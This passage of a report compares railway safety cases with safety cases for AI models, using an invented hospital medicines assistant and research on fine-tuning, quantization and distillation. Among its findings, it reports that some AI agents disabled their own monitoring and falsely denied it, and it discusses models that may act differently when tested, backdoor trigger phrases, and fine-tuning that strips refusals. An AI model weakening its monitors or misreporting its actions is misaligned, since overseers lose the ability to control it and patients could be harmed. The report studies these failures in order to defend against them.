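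*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a narrower argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of one hypothetical large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer has to notice a growing risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses that threshold, and the example allows one month for this as an arbitrary placeholder. The month is much like the safe down time in the actuator's calculation. It also implies that the provider must be able to change deployed copies in time. This matters to customers because a provider can change a model on its own servers within a month but may be unable to change copies that integrators run themselves.

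*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes how, in fields such as aerospace, the developers who can see the design do much of the safety analysis, under independent scrutiny that increases with the potential for harm. It asks whether this approach can still work for general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes further and treats as an open question whether safety cases are the right approach at all for a technology that changes so quickly.

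### An assistant for questions about medicines

Suppose a platform developer lets hospitals offer an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The model provider supplies the model. The platform developer adds software that finds passages in medicine leaflets, and a process for setting up each hospital. One hospital then approves the leaflets, connects the assistant to its website and arranges for its pharmacists to take over when necessary. All the details that follow are invented.

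The analysis can start at the boundary of the assistant, as it did for the signaller's commercial display. The assistant could endanger a patient by showing a dose that is too high, or by stating that two medicines are safe together when they are not. Advice to telephone a pharmacist is usually safe, so the assistant has something close to a fail-safe state. But the delay could be fatal for a patient who has already taken an overdose, so the platform has to display the emergency number at all times, without relying on the model to recognise the emergency.

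The table gives two conditions in the railway template. The provider writes the first for anyone who builds an application on the model, without knowing that one of these applications will be about medicines. The platform developer writes the second for hospitals.

| Field | From the provider | From the platform developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MOD-014 | MED-008 |
| Title | Checking figures before display | Range of questions |
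| Origin | Tests of numerical answers, version 2.1 | Test report for the patient assistant, version 1.4 |
| Hazard | H-05: a person acts on a wrong figure and suffers physical harm | H-11: a patient receives dangerous advice on a kind of question that nobody tested |
| Receiver | Application design | Hospital pharmacy |
| Text | If acting on a wrong figure could injure someone, display the figure only after separate software has found it, with the same unit and subject, in a document approved by the operator. Otherwise, withhold the answer and show whom to contact. | Offer the assistant only to adults who ask in English about tablets or capsules prescribed for themselves. Each month, have a pharmacist read 500 questions chosen at random. If more than 10 fall outside this range, suspend the service until tests have covered them. |
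| Verification | Submit 200 questions, including 50 that no approved document answers. Compare every displayed figure with its document. | Inspect the monthly records and the dates of any suspensions. |

The platform developer closes most of MOD-014 by writing the checking software and recording the test results. It cannot approve leaflets on a hospital's behalf, so it re-exports that part to the hospital pharmacy. The check protects patients the same way the independent device protects the signaller from a faulty display.

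The software would still miss some errors. A leaflet may give a standard dose for adults and a lower one for people with kidney disease. If the model gave the standard dose to a patient with kidney disease, the software would find the figure in the leaflet and accept it. The developer could display the whole passage on dosage instead of a single figure, or send questions that mention kidney disease to a pharmacist. But the developer would first have to identify the hazard, and the knowledge needed to do that comes from pharmacists, not from the provider of a general-purpose model.

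### What 3,000 correct answers can show

Suppose the platform developer puts 3,000 independent questions to the assistant, and pharmacists find no dangerous answers. If the true probability of a dangerous answer is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of answers are dangerous. That limit still allows about 1,000 dangerous answers in a million. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 3 million questions without a failure. A single dangerous answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

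At a hospital whose patients ask 20,000 questions a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 dangerous answers a month, or one every day and a half. That is about 2,700 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a model's wrong answers are systematic faults, which railway engineers leave out of their calculated failure rates. If a separate check stopped 99% of the dangerous answers, one would get through about every five months.

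Even the limit of 0.1% depends on how the developer ran the test. If the 3,000 questions were 300 questions, each worded in ten ways, they might count as only 300 independent trials, and the limit would be about 1%. If the pharmacists overlooked one dangerous answer in five, the 0.1% limit would rise to about 0.125%.

The test questions also have to resemble those that patients ask. Suppose that 2% of real questions fall outside the tested range, perhaps because parents ask about their children, and that the assistant answers 5% of these dangerously. That would add 1,000 dangerous answers per million. Condition MED-008 is meant to detect such a change, but it allows up to 10 unusual questions in a sample of 500, which is the same 2%, so the hospital might need a stricter limit.

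A further doubt is that a foundation model, unlike an actuator, might recognise a test and change its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues list this among the open objections to the RobotCorp case. More test questions of the same kind would not remove the doubt, but the developer could compare the test results with a pharmacist's review of real conversations, which the model should be less likely to treat as tests.

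### What a shared case could save

With a generic case, hospitals would not each have to repeat this work. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to judge an answer, 3,000 answers take 500 hours, and 500 hospitals testing separately would need 250,000 hours. If the platform developer ran the main test once and each hospital checked 300 answers to its own patients' questions, the total would be 25,500 hours. The local test would be too small to re-establish the 0.1% limit, but it could reveal a gross problem, such as leaflets that the retrieval software cannot read.

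Some evidence can come only from the provider. A hospital cannot inspect the training data or the model's internal workings, and it sees only its own patients' complaints. A provider with thousands of customers can notice when the same fault appears at several of them and warn the others.

Written conditions would also show who has to do what. "Use appropriate human oversight" could mean that a pharmacist approves every answer, or that somebody looks at a dashboard once a week. MED-008 is specific enough for an auditor to check at any hospital. A hospital that decided it could not spare a pharmacist to read 500 questions a month would have to admit that the developer's argument no longer covered it.

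### Open-ended use and missing hazard lists

One objection is that nobody can list the hazards of a product with unlimited uses. A signal actuator has one function and few dangerous failures, whereas a false sentence from a language model may be harmless in a story and deadly in a medicine leaflet. There is also no agreed failure rate for the provider to meet. In 2024 the interim international report found that quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI was still very immature, and that it was unclear how to obtain quantitative safety guarantees.

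The European code partly provides a shared list, since it specifies certain systemic risks that every signatory must assess. These risks concern large-scale harm, so they would not include a wrong dose for one patient. For ordinary hazards, it is better to start with the platform, because its developer knows that the users are patients and the subject is medicines. The developer can draw up a list with pharmacists and agree with hospitals how many dangerous answers they would tolerate.

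The missing failure rate is harder to replace. Signalling engineers cannot calculate the rate of systematic faults either, but they have an agreed set of methods for each SIL, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A provider that published a rate from its own tests would still have to justify treating it as a guarantee.

The provider could instead limit its case to a few severe hazards, as the example on misuse does. This would make the work manageable, and every integrator could use the result. But the case would not cover hazards such as a $50 million loss at RobotCorp or a wrong dose for a patient, so integrators would have to understand how little it covered. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a safety case may also leave out important risks, and suggests reviewing each case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is unsafe.

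An integrator would also be unable to verify some conditions. A hospital can check that its software handles an alert from OpenAI's monitoring, but it cannot measure how many problems the monitoring misses. If a provider wrote "use only where monitoring is effective", it would be passing on a condition that only it could meet, which would break CENELEC's rule that conditions must be suitable for auditing. The provider would have to address such matters in its own safety case and let an independent assessor examine the confidential evidence.

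### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, raise the more basic objection that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningless unless it specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lead people to a harmful website. The email may look like ordinary business correspondence, and only the website is malicious. A model that writes the email cannot detect this, so it could refuse every such request only by refusing to write emails at all.

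This is a strong argument against a provider that claims without qualification that its model is safe. It is weaker against a generic product case, because EN 50129 does not treat safety as a property of the product alone either. The actuator's supplier guarantees a failure rate only if somebody tests the channels often enough, and each station still needs its own case. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports dividing safety cases into levels and implies that the product level should contain few unconditional claims.

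It also shows a limit of application conditions, which work because the receiver wants the system to be safe and has a reason to comply. A criminal who wants phishing emails will ignore them. For misuse, the provider has to address the condition to somebody else. That could be the model's host, since Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. They would also put most of the other defences outside the model, for example in email scanners.

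Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to several other kinds of failure. They place overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice outside the essay's scope, and accept that studying models makes sense for that problem. Even on their view, a provider's measurements of how often its model invents a dose would therefore be useful evidence for the hospital, although the leaflets and the check on figures also affect what patients read.

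Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Signalling engineers divide the work in a similar way. The medicines example needs both kinds of measure. Training can make the model less likely to invent doses, and separate software can catch many of those it still invents.

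Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. This resembles the railway's comparison with a reference system. A hospital could compare the assistant with its existing telephone service, where pharmacists also make mistakes and some patients give up before anyone answers. The comparison might justify a rate of dangerous answers that looks unacceptable by itself, but only if somebody has measured the telephone service in the same way.

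### A component that can undo its own conditions

An AI agent whose work gives it access to the system around it may be able to alter or remove the safeguards that check it, whereas a signal actuator cannot change the interlocking's timer or remove the software that tests its channels. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect their misbehaviour.

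In one case, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new setting removed the connection to the monitor to make the program match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

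These two incidents show that an integrator cannot assume that a condition stays closed, though they do not show how often such incidents occur. Suppose the hospital uses an agent built on the same model to maintain the assistant's software. The agent might notice that the reference version has no check on figures and remove the assistant's check to match it. Patients would then see unchecked doses while the hospital's records still showed MOD-014 as closed.

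Barrett and colleagues treat this kind of interference as a separate hazard in their draft safety case for RobotCorp. They include the possibility that an agent could manipulate the safety case or pressure its reviewers, and they conclude that such a case must address how far its own documents count as evidence. As the false denial at OpenAI illustrates, an agent's statement that it has left a safeguard in place is not sufficient evidence to close a condition.

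The railway standard offers a starting point because it requires a supplier to show that faults in less rigorously developed parts cannot reduce the safety of the whole. For the hospital, this would mean running the check on figures under an account that the agent cannot alter. A separate system could also send the check a deliberately wrong dose every hour and stop the assistant if the check missed it. The result would have to go into a log that the agent could not edit.

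## Fine-tuning, quantization and distillation as modifications

The hospital in the medicines example used the provider's model as delivered, but many integrators change the model first. A hospital might fine-tune it on its pharmacists' past answers, or quantize it to run on its own computers. Such a change counts as configuration rather than modification only if the provider has justified it in advance in its safety case, which requires predicting how the change will affect safety.

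### Prompts and tools

A new system prompt (the standing instructions) or a new tool can affect safety, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged and so looks like configuration. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful requests under different system prompts. Before any fine-tuning, the model's answers received the most harmful grade for 1.8% of requests under one prompt and 5.5% under another (about 6 and 18 requests).

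An agent's task and tools may affect the risk more than the choice of model. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compares two of Anthropic's Claude models working as agents. Both committed violations in 60% of data-handling runs and in all research-communication runs, but in at most 5% of runs on system administration or debugging. However, the smaller model completed only 19 runs.

A provider could cover prompts and tools in advance for a limited kind of use, for example by listing the permitted tools and requiring certain safety instructions in every prompt. If an assistant that only displays text gains permission to send emails or change files, it needs a new safety argument, because those actions create new hazards.

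### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when no harm is intended. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data limited the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

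Newer experiments show the same tendency, but the size of the effect varies widely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the models complied with as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers had done the safety training themselves, so commercial models with more extensive safety training may be less fragile.

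The experiments also suggest why fine-tuning damages safety training so easily. The fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal for refusal, but in its final layers the signal for compliance had become stronger. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Randomly chosen training examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most with the safety training, so a provider could not prevent the problem by screening customers' data alone.

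Other studies found smaller average effects. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families, the success rate of attacks rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their originals. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the subject of the training data, so the paper advises measuring every deployed model.

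In some tests, fine-tuning has not made models more harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on tasks such as school mathematics and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. On average, only the smallest model became more harmful, while the two largest changed little and the fourth became less harmful.

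They also found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and that the automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), an earlier study also from Canada's National Research Council, recommends testing under a variety of settings.

Medical training does not reliably make a model safer for medical use. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test in Japanese, the medical version of the smaller Qwen3 model scored 4.50 on safety, down from 5.60 for the original, and the medical version of the larger one scored 4.85, down from 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from medical training. One model family improved consistently, while three others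 got worse.

On this evidence, fine-tuning is normally a modification. The provider knows that fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals, but cannot tell from the customer's data by how much.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave answers expressing a wish to harm people when asked about other things.

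In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, asked both to complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception and power, and used another model to grade the answers. Comparing the two versions separated the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

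GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three others did so in one. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Tests on small models could therefore miss the problem in the large ones that integrators are likely to buy.

The kind of data matters too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The exact rates are uncertain, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

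Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A provider could build such a stopping rule into its tuning service.

An integrator could cause this problem by accident. Suppose the hospital's archive contains many unmarked wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the archive might affect how the model talks to a distressed patient as well as what it writes about doses. The hospital would miss the change in how the model talks to patients if it retested only questions about doses.

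### Quantization

Quantization only rounds the model's existing numbers and adds no new training data, but its effects are not easy to predict. They range from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals. The table gives examples from four studies. GPTQ and AWQ are common methods of converting a model to lower precision.

| Model | Precision or method | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
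| Beam | 8-bit | Harmful requests refused or redirected | +0.8 points | Reflection AI |
| Beam | 4-bit (most layers unchanged in type, experts converted) | Harmful requests refused or redirected | −0.4 points | Reflection AI |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | Safe answers | +0.7 points | *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit GPTQ | Harmful requests refused | −68 points | Kadadekar |
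| Meditron-7B | 4-bit GPTQ | Harmful medical requests refused | −2.9 points | Twagirayezu and Mitra |

These figures come from Beam's own developer, Reflection AI, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests all three precisions that the company released. The 4-bit version stores only the "expert" layers, which hold most of the model's parameters, at 4 bits. The slight gain at 8 bits is probably noise.

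The Gemma figure comes from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026). AWQ, GPTQ and an 8-bit format all left that model within a point of its original score, but a fourth method, SmoothQuant, failed obviously, making almost all of the model's answers unusable.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports less obvious failures in a comparison of 51 versions of six small models. In one popular format, versions at 8, 6 and 5 bits changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. But refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The writing quality of those seven stayed about the same or improved, so an integrator who checked only quality would have approved them all.

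The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much quantization affects safety. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found that one 4-bit method, QUIK, lowered human safety ratings by less than 0.5%. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reported that plain low-bit quantization lowered the safety score of LLaMA3.1-8B from 62.6 to 36.6.

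*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models on medical tasks. At 4 bits, Meditron-7B's refusals fell by 28.3% in relative terms, but it had originally refused only 10.2% of harmful requests, so the loss was about 13 refusals across 450 requests. Qwen2.5-7B's result is more worrying because it kept its accuracy best among the general-purpose models but lost 17.8% of its refusals. Its score on emergency questions also fell, by 9.4% at 8 bits and 26.8% at 4 bits. With only 19 questions, these drops are weak evidence, but the 8-bit drop still fits poorly with the paper's description of 8-bit conversion as universally safe.

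An integrator can also change a model's behaviour substantially without converting the model. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of calculations about the conversation so far, and server software can store this cache at lower precision to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) found that one standard 8-bit cache setting made a Qwen model comply with 30.3% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Another 8-bit setting reduced the figure to 7.1%. Across 11 models, the precision at which refusals collapsed ranged from 6 bits to 2. A safety case that identified only the model's version would not record this setting.

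A provider can treat quantization as configuration if it has converted and tested that particular quantized version, including the server settings. Any other conversion is a modification.

### Distillation

Distillation produces a different model, the student, so the safety case for the original model, the teacher, cannot simply carry over. The student may still acquire some of the teacher's safety behaviour along with its skills. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers that tended either to avoid harm or to accept it. The students shifted in the same direction as their teachers, though the effect was weaker with teachers from the Mistral family. The effect also appeared with a method that used no text written by the teacher.

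Unwanted traits can pass to a student model even when the training data look harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on it, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested it on agents. Although the researchers had filtered the training data, unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points higher than in a control group in another. The results varied widely between training runs.

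Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances transfers less reliably. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers had a hidden trigger that almost always made them refuse. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but those trained on the teachers' full set of probabilities for each next word could inherit much more.

An integrator making a safety argument therefore cannot assume that distillation will preserve a rare but important safeguard, such as referring an unusual overdose question to a pharmacist, or that it will remove a rare fault. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that student models pick up their teachers' mistakes disproportionately.

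The distilled model therefore needs its own product safety case. The original model's safety case can help whoever writes the new one decide what to test. If the original model's provider does the distillation, it can supply the new case with the distilled model.

### When the provider changes the model

A system may be modified even when its integrator changes nothing, because the provider can update the model on its own servers. The railway equivalent would be a supplier replacing the signal actuators overnight.

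According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), European law treats the original provider's later development of a model, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life cycle. That may be sensible for the provider's paperwork, but an integrator's test results apply only to the version it tested.

The provider's checks can change too. In a forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user of OpenAI's tuning service reported that a model had passed the safety checks, but a later attempt with the same data and settings failed. The reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, but did not explain the cause.

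A generic case would need the provider to keep each version available for a stated period and to give notice before withdrawing it. It should also state which guarantees the provider has retested on each new version. Otherwise, all the integrators would have to repeat their own tests after every update. One round of local tests would take the hospitals in the medicines example 25,000 hours.

### Tuning on the provider's servers

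A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can control the process and inspect the result. Microsoft checks the training data on its Azure service, then simulates conversations with the tuned model to look for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company also checks all fine-tuned models.

If a fine-tuning service withheld every model that failed a named set of tests, a generic safety case could claim that all the models it released had passed them. This claim would be useful even though the provider could not predict how each customer's data would affect the model.

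The claim would cover only what the tests covered. A general test for hateful or violent answers would not show whether a model had begun to invent doses. A dishonest customer might also evade the tests. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests contained a secret phrase.

### Testing the worst plausible version

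A provider that releases a model's weights (its parameters) cannot control what others do with them, but it can try to make the most dangerous version itself before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI with the open-weight model gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models.

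The result was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not substantially so. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's safety advisory group also concluded that the larger model did not reach the "High" threshold. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

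Such a test would let a generic case claim that no plausible fine-tuning could give the model certain dangerous abilities. The claim needs few application conditions because it does not depend on the integrator's good behaviour. But it assumes that OpenAI's engineers tuned the model about as well as anyone else could, and better methods or data might later weaken it. It also does not cover ordinary refusals or wrong doses.

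### A declared range of changes

The provider could also state which changes its safety case covers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a related document, a safety card. Anyone who modifies the model would mark which parts of the card are still valid and which need new tests, and would test even changes that seem minor.

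A railway supplier can declare a continuous range for the signal actuator's test interval, because a shorter interval always gives a lower rate of dangerous failures. A model provider has no such rule for fine-tuning. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, so testing a model after one pass and after five could miss a worse version in between. Limiting the number of examples would not help much either, because 100 examples did a lot of damage in the work of Guo and colleagues.

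For quantization, listing the permitted versions is safer than permitting a range. The provider could list the versions it has tested, as Reflection AI did with Beam, along with permitted cache settings. For fine-tuning, it could prescribe a procedure that ends with a test. An invented condition might read: "After the last change, the integrator must run test set R on the model at the precision to be deployed. The integrator must not deploy the model if it refuses fewer than 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests or answers fewer than 900 of the 1,000 harmless ones." The second limit prevents an integrator from passing with a model that refuses everything.

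The generic case could then include the claim that any model made by this procedure met those limits on test set R. The procedure resembles the configuration process in a generic application safety case. The condition specifies the deployed precision because changes can interact. For example, Twagirayezu and Mitra found that BioMistral-7B, a model with additional medical training, lost 19.7% of its score on one medical examination when quantized to 4 bits, more than any general-purpose model tested.

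### Retesting and repair by the integrator

Retesting costs little compared with training a model, but a small test can miss a serious change. Suppose the original refuses 90% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refuses 85%. An integrator would need about 680 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 requests each, random variation could easily hide the difference. Testing both versions on the same requests may reduce the number needed.

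The provider can supply the test requests, the original model's answers and the judge. Without a common judge, two integrators could reach different conclusions about the same model. The generic case could then include the claim that a modified version that passes is worse than the original by at most a stated margin on those tests. The integrator would still have to test for the hazards of its own application.

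Providers might also supply a repair for fine-tuned models. In *SafeGene*, a reusable add-on reduced the average success rate of attacks to 28.4%, lower than before fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy. *NeST* (2026) reports a larger reduction across ten fine-tuned models, from 53.8% to 0.8%. A generic case could cite such results as evidence that the repair usually works. Because the repair is another modification, the integrator would have to apply it before the final test.

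### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The AI Act does not specify when changing a general-purpose model makes somebody its provider, but guidelines from the European Commission (2025) address this. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

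According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that becomes a provider has obligations only for its modification. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and a spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not carry the full burden.

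Most fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reports that it typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, customers can see improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 55 million times higher than that.

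The Act applies a different test to high-risk AI systems than to models. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. An integrator that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25, and the system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4).

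This is close to the railway's distinction between configuration and modification. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A declared range of changes would have a clear legal use under that exemption.

### Comparison with a reference model

The EU's code of practice offers providers a shorter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not score materially higher on relevant capability tests, and the provider must not foresee materially different risks or know of any other difference that could increase the risk. Providers of qualifying models need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of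 the Code of Practice*. METR, which evaluates AI models, includes a step for this comparison in its example safety framework (METR, 2025).

The method resembles the railway practice of comparing a system with a reference system. For a quantized model, the capability tests would be the least informative part, because Kadadekar found that refusals can drop sharply while quality stays about the same. The provider would have to compare the safeguards directly. An integrator could use the method for its own safety case, but it usually knows much less about the original model than the provider.

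### Computing power or effect on safety

The tests can give different results for the same change. Suppose an integrator fine-tunes a model on 100 examples and the model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 60%.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One-third guideline for models | The integrator does not become the model's provider |
| Substantial modification of a high-risk system | Depends on whether the original assessment planned for the change and whether the system still meets the Act's requirements |
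| "Similarly safe or safer" | A provider that made this change could hardly rely on the comparison |
| Clause 8.3 of EN 50129 | The change affects safety, so the project repeats the affected work and updates the safety case |

An integrator can apply the compute guideline before training starts, and two lawyers should get the same answer from it. The railway test instead requires somebody to judge or measure the effect on safety, and engineers sometimes judge it wrongly, as they did in Hong Kong.

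The guideline determines who has a provider's legal duties, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether old safety evidence remains valid. A change that takes little compute can remove most of a model's refusals, and one that takes far more might leave them intact. For the safety case, the integrator needs to ask what effect the change has, as the railway scheme does. For most fine-tuning, it can find out only by testing the finished model.
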